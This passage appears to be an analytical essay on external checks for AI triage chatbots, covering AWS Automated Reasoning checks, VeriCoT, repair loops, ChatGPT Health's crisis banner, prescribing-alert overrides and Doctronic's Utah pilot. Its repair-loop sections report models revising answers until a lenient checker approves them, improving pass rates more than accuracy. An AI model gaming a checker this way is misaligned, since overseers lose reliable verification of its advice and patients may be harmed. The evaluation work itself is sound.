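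Triage also lacks some of the conditions that make these checks work in aircraft. An aircraft's sensors report its state many times a second, while half the Mount Sinai vignettes contain no measurements and each patient sends one message. Engineers can calculate the region from which a controller can recover, but physicians disagree about where the line between C and D lies. The fallback also has to be safe to use often. A backup flight controller can land the plane, but sending every patient with a cautious explanation to the emergency department will make patients who can't breathe wait longer.

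## Tests of validators and other external checks

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a validator called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports test results. All but one of the researchers on the later version work for AWS.

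### From a written policy to a verdict

The paper's worked example is a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of credit and pay up to half the fee with them, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't.

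The service checks the chatbot's answer in four steps:

1. Before any questions arrive, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates them into variables and rules. For example, if it is low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. The company's staff can inspect, test and correct the rules.
2. Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. Here the premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that the visitor has $35.40. The claim is that the visitor can't enter.
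3. A solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, tests whether the claim has to be true, has to be false, or could be either.
4. The service returns a finding, along with the rules or example cases behind it.

The finding is "Valid" if the claim is true in every case that satisfies the policy's rules and the premises, and "Invalid" if it is false in every such case. If the claim is true in some of these cases and false in others, the finding is "Satisfiable". If the premises contradict the rules, the finding is "Impossible". Three other findings cover failures before the solver runs: the translations differ, the text doesn't fit the policy's variables, or the text is too long.

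The park answer is Satisfiable. Without credits, the senior would pay $35.75, which is over budget. Buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

A triage policy could contain the rule that likely ketoacidosis requires the emergency department. If the translators took "ketoacidosis is likely" from the chatbot's explanation, letter C would be Invalid, and the service would act as a comparison rule. If they took a ketone reading from the patient's message, it would act as an input rule. The customer doesn't fully control which happens, because the service sorts the text into premises and claims.

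The service also doesn't block answers. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that it works only in "detect mode", so the customer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it, ask the user a question or fall back on a default. In two of the three ways to call the service, a developer who forgets to tag the text gets no check and no error message, only a usage count of zero.

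A Valid finding covers only the parts of the answer that the service translated. When the service can't translate anything, AWS treats the answer as off topic and suggests showing it without this check. That may suit a refund chatbot asked about the weather, but in triage, a nurse might need to read an explanation that doesn't fit any of the rules' variables.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the general release of automated reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure as "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". Neither announcement names the test that produced it.

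The paper does report a figure above 99%, but for what it calls soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all decisions).

The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of them valid and 186 invalid. The researchers made most of the invalid answers from valid ones by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each answer through the test three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had corrected.

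The service wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%), and it judged 42.4% of all answers correctly. A checker can score well on soundness by approving very little. On this test, a program that approved 3% of answers at random would also reach 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score, so they also report the share of valid answers approved.

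The table compares the service with other methods on the same answers. The judges are language models that read the policy and the answer, then give a verdict without using a solver. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses from a model and checks whether they are consistent.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
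| AWS service, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 6.8% |
| AWS service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Three judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 10.8% |

With a single translation, the solver did no better than a language model acting as judge. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved correct approvals, so much of the improvement came from approving fewer answers. The remaining difference could be due to chance. Because each answer was run three times, the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers.

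The solver's clearer advantage is that a person or another program can check the reason it gives for its verdict. A judge model's written reasons have the same problems as any other model's explanations.

The more worrying result for escalation is that unapproved answers were only slightly more likely to be bad than answers overall. The service withheld approval in 1,510 decisions, and 36% of those answers were bad, compared with 33% of all answers in the test. A hospital that sent every unapproved answer to a nurse would have sent 89% of all answers. Escalating only Invalid findings would be closer to what Jones proposed and might work much better, but the published counts don't separate Invalid findings from failed translations.

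Correcting a validator's rules by hand helps. In a case study of an airline's customer service policy, the uncorrected rules approved 2 of 18 bad answers and 11 of 44 valid ones. After several hours of corrections, they approved none of the bad answers and 20 of the valid ones. However, only about a third of these tests were new to the people who made the corrections. With only 18 bad answers, even a validator that wrongly approves one in ten would have a 15% chance of approving none.

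A typical error in the uncorrected rules was a missed exception. The policy refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a different section lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The service found that the two rules could not both be satisfied. Medical guidelines also have general rules with exceptions, as in the case of the runner whose blood in the urine would normally need a doctor's attention. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

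### Checking each step of the reasoning

The AWS service tests answers against a policy supplied in advance. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from earlier steps, the source documents or common sense. This is closer to a general comparison rule, because the recommendation is the last step of the chain.

In VeriCoT, a language model translates each reasoning step into logic, and a solver compares it with what the reasoning has already established. VeriCoT reports a contradiction if the step conflicts with that, and moves on if the step follows from it. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, a language model proposes premises that would support it, and VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded when none of them is enough. If VeriCoT can't translate a step into logic, it reports the step as untranslatable.

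The researchers tested reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about US tax law (SARA). The last column of the table is calculated from their published rates.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Answers right when reasoning passed | Answers right when reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
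| Biomedical | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing Feng and colleagues' check is good evidence that the answer to a logic puzzle is right, but on biomedical questions, answers that passed were about as likely to be right as answers that failed. A hospital therefore could not use a failed check on medical reasoning as a sign of bad advice. The verdicts on the reasoning may still have been correct, because Feng and colleagues designed the check to find unsupported reasoning, and an answer can be right despite an unsupported step.

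The supporting premises are another difficulty for triage. If an explanation notes that the asthma patient can speak in full sentences and then recommends waiting, a language model could propose the premise that such patients don't need emergency care, and the recommendation would then follow. VeriCoT can use a second model to judge the premises, and on the tax questions that model accepted 83.9% of the common-sense ones. VeriCoT does at least write the premise down, so a doctor could read it and object.

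### Returning the errors to the model

A checker can also send its findings back to the model, which gives the model outside information that it lacks when it reviews its own answer unaided.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) describes a method in which a language model proposes a plan and external checkers test it. If they find an error, such as a move that the rules don't allow, the model receives it in a new prompt and tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out. A poor model produces fewer plans that pass, but if the checkers are correct, every plan that passes is correct too.

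*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's o1 models on five hard sets of problems, including rearranging long stacks of blocks and planning a trip through ten cities. The success rate reached 94% on one set, which involved colouring the points of a network so that connected points had different colours. In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in the loop did at least as well as a larger one.

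Newer models need the loop less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a task as solved only if a standard plan-checking program called VAL accepted the plan. As the title indicates, the best models now compete with specialised planning software. That undercuts the older paper's claim that language models can't plan, but not its case for a checker, since the test still relied on VAL to judge the plans. The models had only one attempt at each task, so the test didn't measure how much error messages would help.

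Planning is unusually well suited to external checks because the problem and the plan are both written in formal languages. The checker doesn't have to interpret prose, and everyone agrees on which moves are legal.

The repair loop is less reliable when the rules come from ordinary text. An and colleagues used policies from six businesses and returned the service's findings to a language model, which revised its answers. The share of answers approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds, although the same service determined which answers were approved. Within five rounds, 83% of answers that started as Invalid were approved, compared with 69% of those that started as Satisfiable and only 25% of those whose translations had disagreed. A clear statement of what is missing helps a model much more than a report that the checker couldn't interpret the answer.

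A lenient checker can make a repair loop dangerous, because a model that gets many attempts will eventually produce something that passes. The AWS test set included 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the document. After up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to one of them. Three judges, who all had to agree, approved answers to nine, and each of the other three methods approved answers to all 14. This is the paper's best evidence for the strict approach, though it comes from only 14 questions.

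When Feng and colleagues returned VeriCoT's findings to the model, the share of reasoning that passed the check rose by 15 points on logic puzzles, 8 on biomedical questions and 10 on tax law. Accuracy changed by −1.7, +0.6 and +1.4 points, respectively. The feedback mostly helped the model write reasoning that the checker accepted, with little effect on accuracy.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse the choice between strict and lenient checkers theoretically. The checkers they study learn from examples instead of following fixed rules. They prove that allowing one more wrong acceptance can sometimes prevent an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. They also argue that rejecting good reasoning often does less harm than accepting bad reasoning, because the system can ask the model to try again. In triage, that holds only if the retry is quick and the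 patient is still there. Otherwise each wrong rejection takes up a nurse's time or sends someone to hospital unnecessarily.

### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

Tests of the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, a safeguard already in use, show how an external check can fail without anyone noticing. What triggers the banner isn't public, so its failures aren't evidence for or against fixed rules specifically.

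The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers (18%) to messages describing suicidal thoughts, and it did not consistently appear more often when the danger was greater. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* sorts the seven scenarios by risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had identified a method of suicide, and in 23 of 96 answers to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method.

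All 16 of those appearances in the highest-risk group came from one patient, and the banner disappeared from all 16 answers when the researchers added normal clinical data. Normal blood results have no bearing on whether someone who has chosen a method needs a crisis line. Two other patients in this group, a sleep-deprived new parent and someone in acute stress, did not get the banner in any of 32 answers.

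For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, the warning banner appeared more often with clinical data than without. Clinical data therefore don't always suppress the banner, and a theory such as "long messages hide the warning" doesn't fit the results.

A developer who had tested only the first patient, without laboratory values, would have concluded that the banner worked every time. A hospital could test its own validator for this kind of failure by adding irrelevant facts to a message and checking that the verdict stays the same. Jones's proposal includes such stress tests for the model, and the banner results suggest that the safeguard needs them too.

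### Red-flag checks in medicine

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* is the most relevant medical evaluation from 2026. It describes TRACE, which replaces a production system in which a language model read a list of danger signs and decided by itself whether a query was an emergency. In TRACE, the model extracts the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, and structured rules make the decision.

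Unlike a chatbot constrained by rules, the model in this design no longer makes a recommendation, so there is none to contradict its reasoning. It can still miss a symptom or invent one.

The team checked repeatability by running the same configuration three times on its validation queries. Average recall, the share of emergencies found, was 0.867, and average F1 was 0.767. These figures imply that the configuration missed about 13% of emergencies and that about three in ten of its alarms were false. They are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team had used the same queries to improve its prompts. Recall varied by less than one percentage point between runs, which suggests that extraction by a model can be fairly repeatable, at least in its overall results.

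*MAGR-TCM* reports that the red-flag mechanism in a system for gynaecology consultations in traditional Chinese medicine caught all 10 emergencies and let all 20 routine cases through. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because a mechanism that caught only 80% of emergencies would still catch all 10 about 11% of the time. The systems it was compared with had no emergency alarm, so it was certain to beat them.

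A hospital might prefer a second language model to a set of rules because someone has to write the rules. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together on real messages from Medicaid patients. When either model could flag a case, the pair caught 29.7% of the cases that needed flagging and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the others. When both had to agree, they caught 1.8%. The results when either could flag were almost the same as Claude's alone, because Claude had already flagged nearly everything that Gemini did. This overlap is a direct medical example of the shared errors that make a second model a weak check.

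None of these studies measured how adding fixed red-flag rules to a consumer chatbot changes the number of emergencies it misses and the number of patients it sends to hospital unnecessarily. That would be the most direct test of the proposal.

### Errors in translation

Amazon's service, VeriCoT and TRACE all need a language model to turn prose into something a program can test. If the model translates the prose incorrectly, even a correct solver or rule can test the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues concede that VeriCoT proves only that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises, not that the original text is right.

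*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had models translate plans into a formal language so that a program could check them. The program couldn't run GPT-4o's translations in 34.61% of cases, or GPT-5's in 6.87%. Such errors are easy to notice, but some of GPT-5's translations ran and passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Better models may therefore make fewer translation errors overall, but with a larger share going unnoticed.

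Missing conditions are a common kind of silent error. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well models translate written access policies into code. If a policy allows patients to see "their own records", the code has to check who owns the record. The models left out such ownership conditions 60% of the time and status conditions, such as "pending", 44% of the time. The code still ran, but it would have given people access to other people's records.

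The researchers reduced both rates to zero on their test data with a simple fixed check. It searches the original policy for phrases such as "their own", looks for the matching condition in the code, and returns an error to the model if the condition is missing. A triage validator could check its extraction step the same way. If an explanation contains "DKA" but the extracted claims don't include ketoacidosis, the validator should reject the extraction. A check like this finds only the omissions its developers anticipated.

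Requiring a fixed output format doesn't solve the problem either. In Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), a model summarised factory shift logs in a fixed format. Every summary was well formed, but none contained all the required content. The engineers then used ordinary software to copy every value already in the log, such as times and severity levels, and used the model only for questions that needed interpretation. After further fixes, all the summaries were complete, though the test used only 15 synthetic logs.

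The later fixes dealt mostly with sections that were empty because nothing had happened. The software now records what it examined and that it found nothing, so a reader can distinguish this from a failure. A triage validator must also distinguish a patient with normal ketones from one whose ketones nobody measured. If the reading is in a hospital's medical record, software can copy it without translation, but it can't do this with the claims in a chatbot's explanation.

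Amazon addresses this problem by having three models translate the text and trusting the result only if they agree, though this confirms fewer valid answers. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It uses fixed linguistic analysis to derive possible logical readings of a sentence, and certifies a model's translation only if the translation is equivalent to one of them. If the analysis is inconclusive, the test abstains. The guarantee depends on every derived reading being acceptable, and a certificate doesn't show which reading the writer intended.

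Even a perfect logical translation would leave some of the medical question open. One of ChatGPT Health's asthma explanations says that the patient's condition "is unstable and needs prompt treatment". Translating that sentence correctly would not settle whether "prompt" is compatible with letter C. Somebody has to decide whether "prompt" means today or within two days, and write that into the rules.

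## Field evidence on what happens after a case is flagged

A flag helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and reviewers who get too many flags may stop reading them carefully. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and 1% of them contain a contradiction. Its validator catches 80% of those 100 answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Reviewers receive 575 flags a day, of which 80 (14%) mark an actual contradiction.

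If *π* is the share of answers with a contradiction, *s* the share of those that the validator catches, and *w* the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*w*).

| Contradictions caught | False alarms | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
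| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | about 50 | 62% |

Detecting every contradiction would hardly improve the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all flags come from the much larger group of consistent answers. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% leaves reviewers with about 130 flags a day, most of them correct. Assuming each flag takes three minutes to review, daily review time falls from about 29 hours to six and a half.

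A reviewer could easily fall into the habit of releasing flagged answers unread, because this would be the right decision for 86% of the 575 flags. But the reviewer would also release all 80 contradictions.

### What doctors do with prescribing alerts

Hospitals already check drug prescriptions with fixed rules and human review. A program compares the prescription with the patient's other drugs, allergies and laboratory results, and shows an alert if a rule matches. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

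Doctors override most alerts in many hospitals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts in a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites override rates from 49% to 96% in other studies, but in its own sample of 46,212 medication alerts, doctors accepted 71% to 78%, depending on whether the patient was an outpatient, an inpatient or in the emergency room.

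A doctor who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. In the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the two most common reasons doctors gave for an override were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If the doctors did what they wrote, about 60% of the overrides followed the advice in some form.

Many other overrides are sensible. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. If both figures describe the same sort of alert, doctors accept about 10 of every 100 alerts, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. They may therefore dismiss more of the important alerts than they accept.

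Doctors also know things that the rule doesn't take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). Acceptance rates calculated by subtraction from the published counts were 96% for patients with no earlier prescription for such a drug and 40% for patients with one. A doctor might reasonably think that a patient who has taken the drug before can take it again, though earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for them.

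Alerts seem to change prescribing even though many are overridden. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported an improvement. The share was lower among the randomised trials (8 of 13) than among the before-and-after and time-series studies (50 of 56), so the weaker designs may exaggerate the benefit. Most of the studies also failed the review's quality criteria. For example, only two of the trials are known to have concealed which group the next participant would join. Of the 11 studies that measured patient outcomes, seven found a benefit.

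The best evidence for sending fewer alerts comes from Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial in which units switched, at different, randomly chosen times, to alerts only for interactions that matter in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that in the finished trial of 9,887 patients, doctors with the tailored alerts gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

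Rules need ongoing maintenance. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital where staff removed two kinds of alert after a survey of physicians. One kind labeled a drug "powerful" without asking doctors to do anything. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives an example closer to triage, an alert meant to help nurses find inpatients with suicidal thoughts. The alert uses diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list, not the reason for admission, and nurses can't act from within it.

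### How far this carries over to chatbot answers

Rules that check measured values carry over best. In Bell and colleagues' review, alerts that compare a drug order with a laboratory result improved prescribing in 9 of the 11 studies that isolated their effect. An input rule on ketones makes a similar check on similar data. A comparison rule has to interpret prose first, so its false alarm rate could be quite different, and nobody has published that rate for a validator on real triage conversations.

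The reviewers also differ. A prescribing alert interrupts the doctor who wrote the order. That doctor usually knows the patient and may want to defend the decision. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer has no decision of their own to defend, but may know only what the patient typed. I expect that reviewer to override fewer flags and to have less information for deciding which ones to override, but this is a guess because the alert studies don't test it.

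The consequences of a wrong override also differ. When a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, a pharmacist may still catch the bad prescription. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions of antimicrobial agents* describes a hospital that sent pharmacists a second alert about one risky drug combination. The alert to doctors reduced these prescriptions but left many in place, and the second alert led pharmacists to query more of them. When a reviewer wrongly releases a chatbot's advice to wait, no one else checks it before the patient reads it.

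Override rates from hospitals therefore shouldn't be used to predict those in a triage service. The case for fewer, better-targeted flags is stronger, because both the arithmetic and the Dutch trial support it.

### Reviewers who read the AI's explanation

A reviewer who opens a flagged case may see the chatbot's explanation and, if it is persuasive, abandon a correct judgment. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

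The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones, a much better ratio of corrections to new errors than most of the models achieved when reviewing their own work. The results were worse when the AI was wrong, which is when a validator's reviewers are needed. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times.

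| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the right answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The table doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The numbers are also small. But 17 of the 48 physicians gave up a correct answer, even though committing to an answer before seeing the AI's should have protected them.

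Explanations were also a poor safeguard in earlier experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

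Results from pathology appear more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, a tenth of the wrong predictions. However, in some of the other cases the pathologist may have been wrong even without the AI, so the share of correct judgments lost could be higher than a tenth.

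*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They corrected a wrong judgment after good advice in only 29. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so the 7% understates how often experts gave in to bad advice.

Time pressure didn't change that 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites older research in which people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip their own checks. A reviewer with 575 flags to clear is under a roughly similar load.

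None of these experiments used flagged contradictions, and the kind of explanation probably matters. Most of the ketoacidosis explanations name the danger, so reading them should help a reviewer reject letter C. The asthma explanations give reasons to wait, and a reviewer who reads one first might agree. A hospital could show the reviewer the patient's message and the rule that fired, ask them to choose a letter, and show the chatbot's explanation only afterwards. Chanda's results suggest that the reviewer should then need a specific reason to change the letter.

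### A deployed service with published escalation rates

Since around the start of 2026, Doctronic, a US company, has been running an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah under an agreement with the state. The system handles about 190 common drugs, but it can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when a case goes to a physician. In one trigger, which is close to an input rule, the system compares the patient's photograph of a pill bottle or label with a national prescription database and escalates if the database has a newer prescription with a different dose. It also escalates when information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety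 thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The state published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Physicians wanted more information in 9% of the recommended renewals and thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows.

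| | Physician saw no need to escalate | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | about 65.5 | about 6.5 |
| AI escalated | about 9 | about 19 |

69% of the flags were justified, and the system flagged about three-quarters of the cases that the physicians thought needed more attention. These rates look much better than 14%, mainly because about a quarter of the requests needed attention. The system wrongly escalated nearly 12% of the requests that didn't need it. With contradictions in only 1% of answers, the same false alarm rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

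Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either the first or a second physician agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals, a more favorable figure. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, and one approval was enough, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has commissioned an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as with one another, which suggests that some of the 9% is ordinary disagreement between doctors.

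The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents. At that point a clinician still had to authorise every request, so the update provides little evidence about what happens when the AI decides alone. Under the agreement, physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then review 5% to 10% a month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase.

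Doctronic's AI system decides which cases to escalate, without a separate set of fixed rules, so the pilot doesn't test Jones's proposal. It does show that a workable escalation path needs a clinician to take the case and enough time to reach one. When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, the service arranged a telehealth appointment, according to the state data sheet that Human Progress quotes. Most renewals can wait a day for a physician, unlike ketoacidosis.

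### Five ways to respond to a flag

| Response | If the flag is real | If the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The patient doesn't see the bad advice but gets no other advice | The patient loses a sound answer |
| Replace it with more cautious advice | The patient gets safer advice at once | The patient may go to hospital unnecessarily |
| Ask the user a question | The reply may settle the case | The patient has to wait, and some will leave |
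| Let the model retry | The model may fix the advice, or merely reword the explanation | The model may spoil a sound answer |
| Call a person | A clinician can correct the advice | Staff lose time and the patient has to wait |

Blocking a recommendation can be unsafe, because a frightened patient who gets no answer may stay at home. A near-total block can cause problems even when a doctor is present. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert reduced use of the combination, but it also delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led to others coming off warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, although the review doesn't class these consequences as detrimental to patients.

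Replacing the advice is fast and needs no staff, but it turns every false alarm into over-triage. In the example above, a validator that replaced every flagged answer with advice to go to the emergency department would correct 80 answers a day and send up to 495 people there unnecessarily, about six for each correction. With false alarms at 0.5%, it would send about 50 people unnecessarily, fewer than one for each correction. ChatGPT Health already over-triages many patients who could stay at home, so a hospital should reserve replacement for rules with very few false alarms.

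Asking a question is less burdensome when one missing fact would decide the case. It would do little to help the diabetic patient who had already supplied her laboratory results, because the service had the facts and still gave the wrong letter. The service also needs a default for people who don't reply. It could show cautious advice along with the question, though this would cause some over-triage.

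Retrying takes only seconds of computing, but most repairs failed in the experiments described earlier. A second answer that passes the comparison rule may have passed because its explanation no longer mentions "ketoacidosis". The validator should therefore keep the first explanation and release the new answer only if its letter resolves the original flag. With this check in place, replacing the letter directly gives nearly the same result in fewer steps.

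A clinician can weigh context that no rule covers, but clinician review is the most expensive option. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal when the pilot began, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, and its proposal to the state lists an ordinary video visit at $39.

A service can also match the response to the severity of the flag. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool used by Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks clinicians' decisions and shows a green, yellow or red light. Yellow is advisory, and only red forces the clinician to review the case before going on. Penda had previously used fixed decision trees, which handled the variety of cases its clinicians saw poorly. A triage validator could require a review only when a case breaks one of a few reliable rules, and let the other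 rules add a question or a line of advice.

### When no clinician is on duty

Penda has a clinician in the room, and Doctronic has physicians under contract in every US state, but a consumer chatbot may have neither. If 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, as Mount Sinai's figure suggests, and one in a hundred needs triage, 400,000 answers would produce 23,000 flags a day at the rates in the first example. Reviewing them would take 1,150 hours, or about 144 eight-hour shifts. If the false alarm rate were 0.5%, it would take about 32 shifts. A large company could pay for that, but it would also need clinicians who are licensed where the patients live and who work through the night.

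Responsibility is a harder problem than staffing. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the Utah contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, and the state has since worked on clearer terms. It is also expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. A chatbot company that hired reviewers would be taking on decisions about individual patients, which it might prefer to avoid.

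The company could instead show the flag to the user. People in the experiment by Park and colleagues noticed most contradictions, but they weren't ill and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. A message such as "this answer mentions ketoacidosis, which needs emergency care" would be more useful than a warning that the answer is inconsistent, because the patient can act on it. But such a message is in effect replacement advice, and would lead to the same over-triage.

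Without clinicians to review flagged answers immediately, an automatic response has to protect the patient, most plausibly through a few rules with low false alarm rates. Clinicians could still read a sample of flagged and released answers the next day to help the company improve its rules, but that would be too late for a patient with ketoacidosis whom the chatbot had told to wait.
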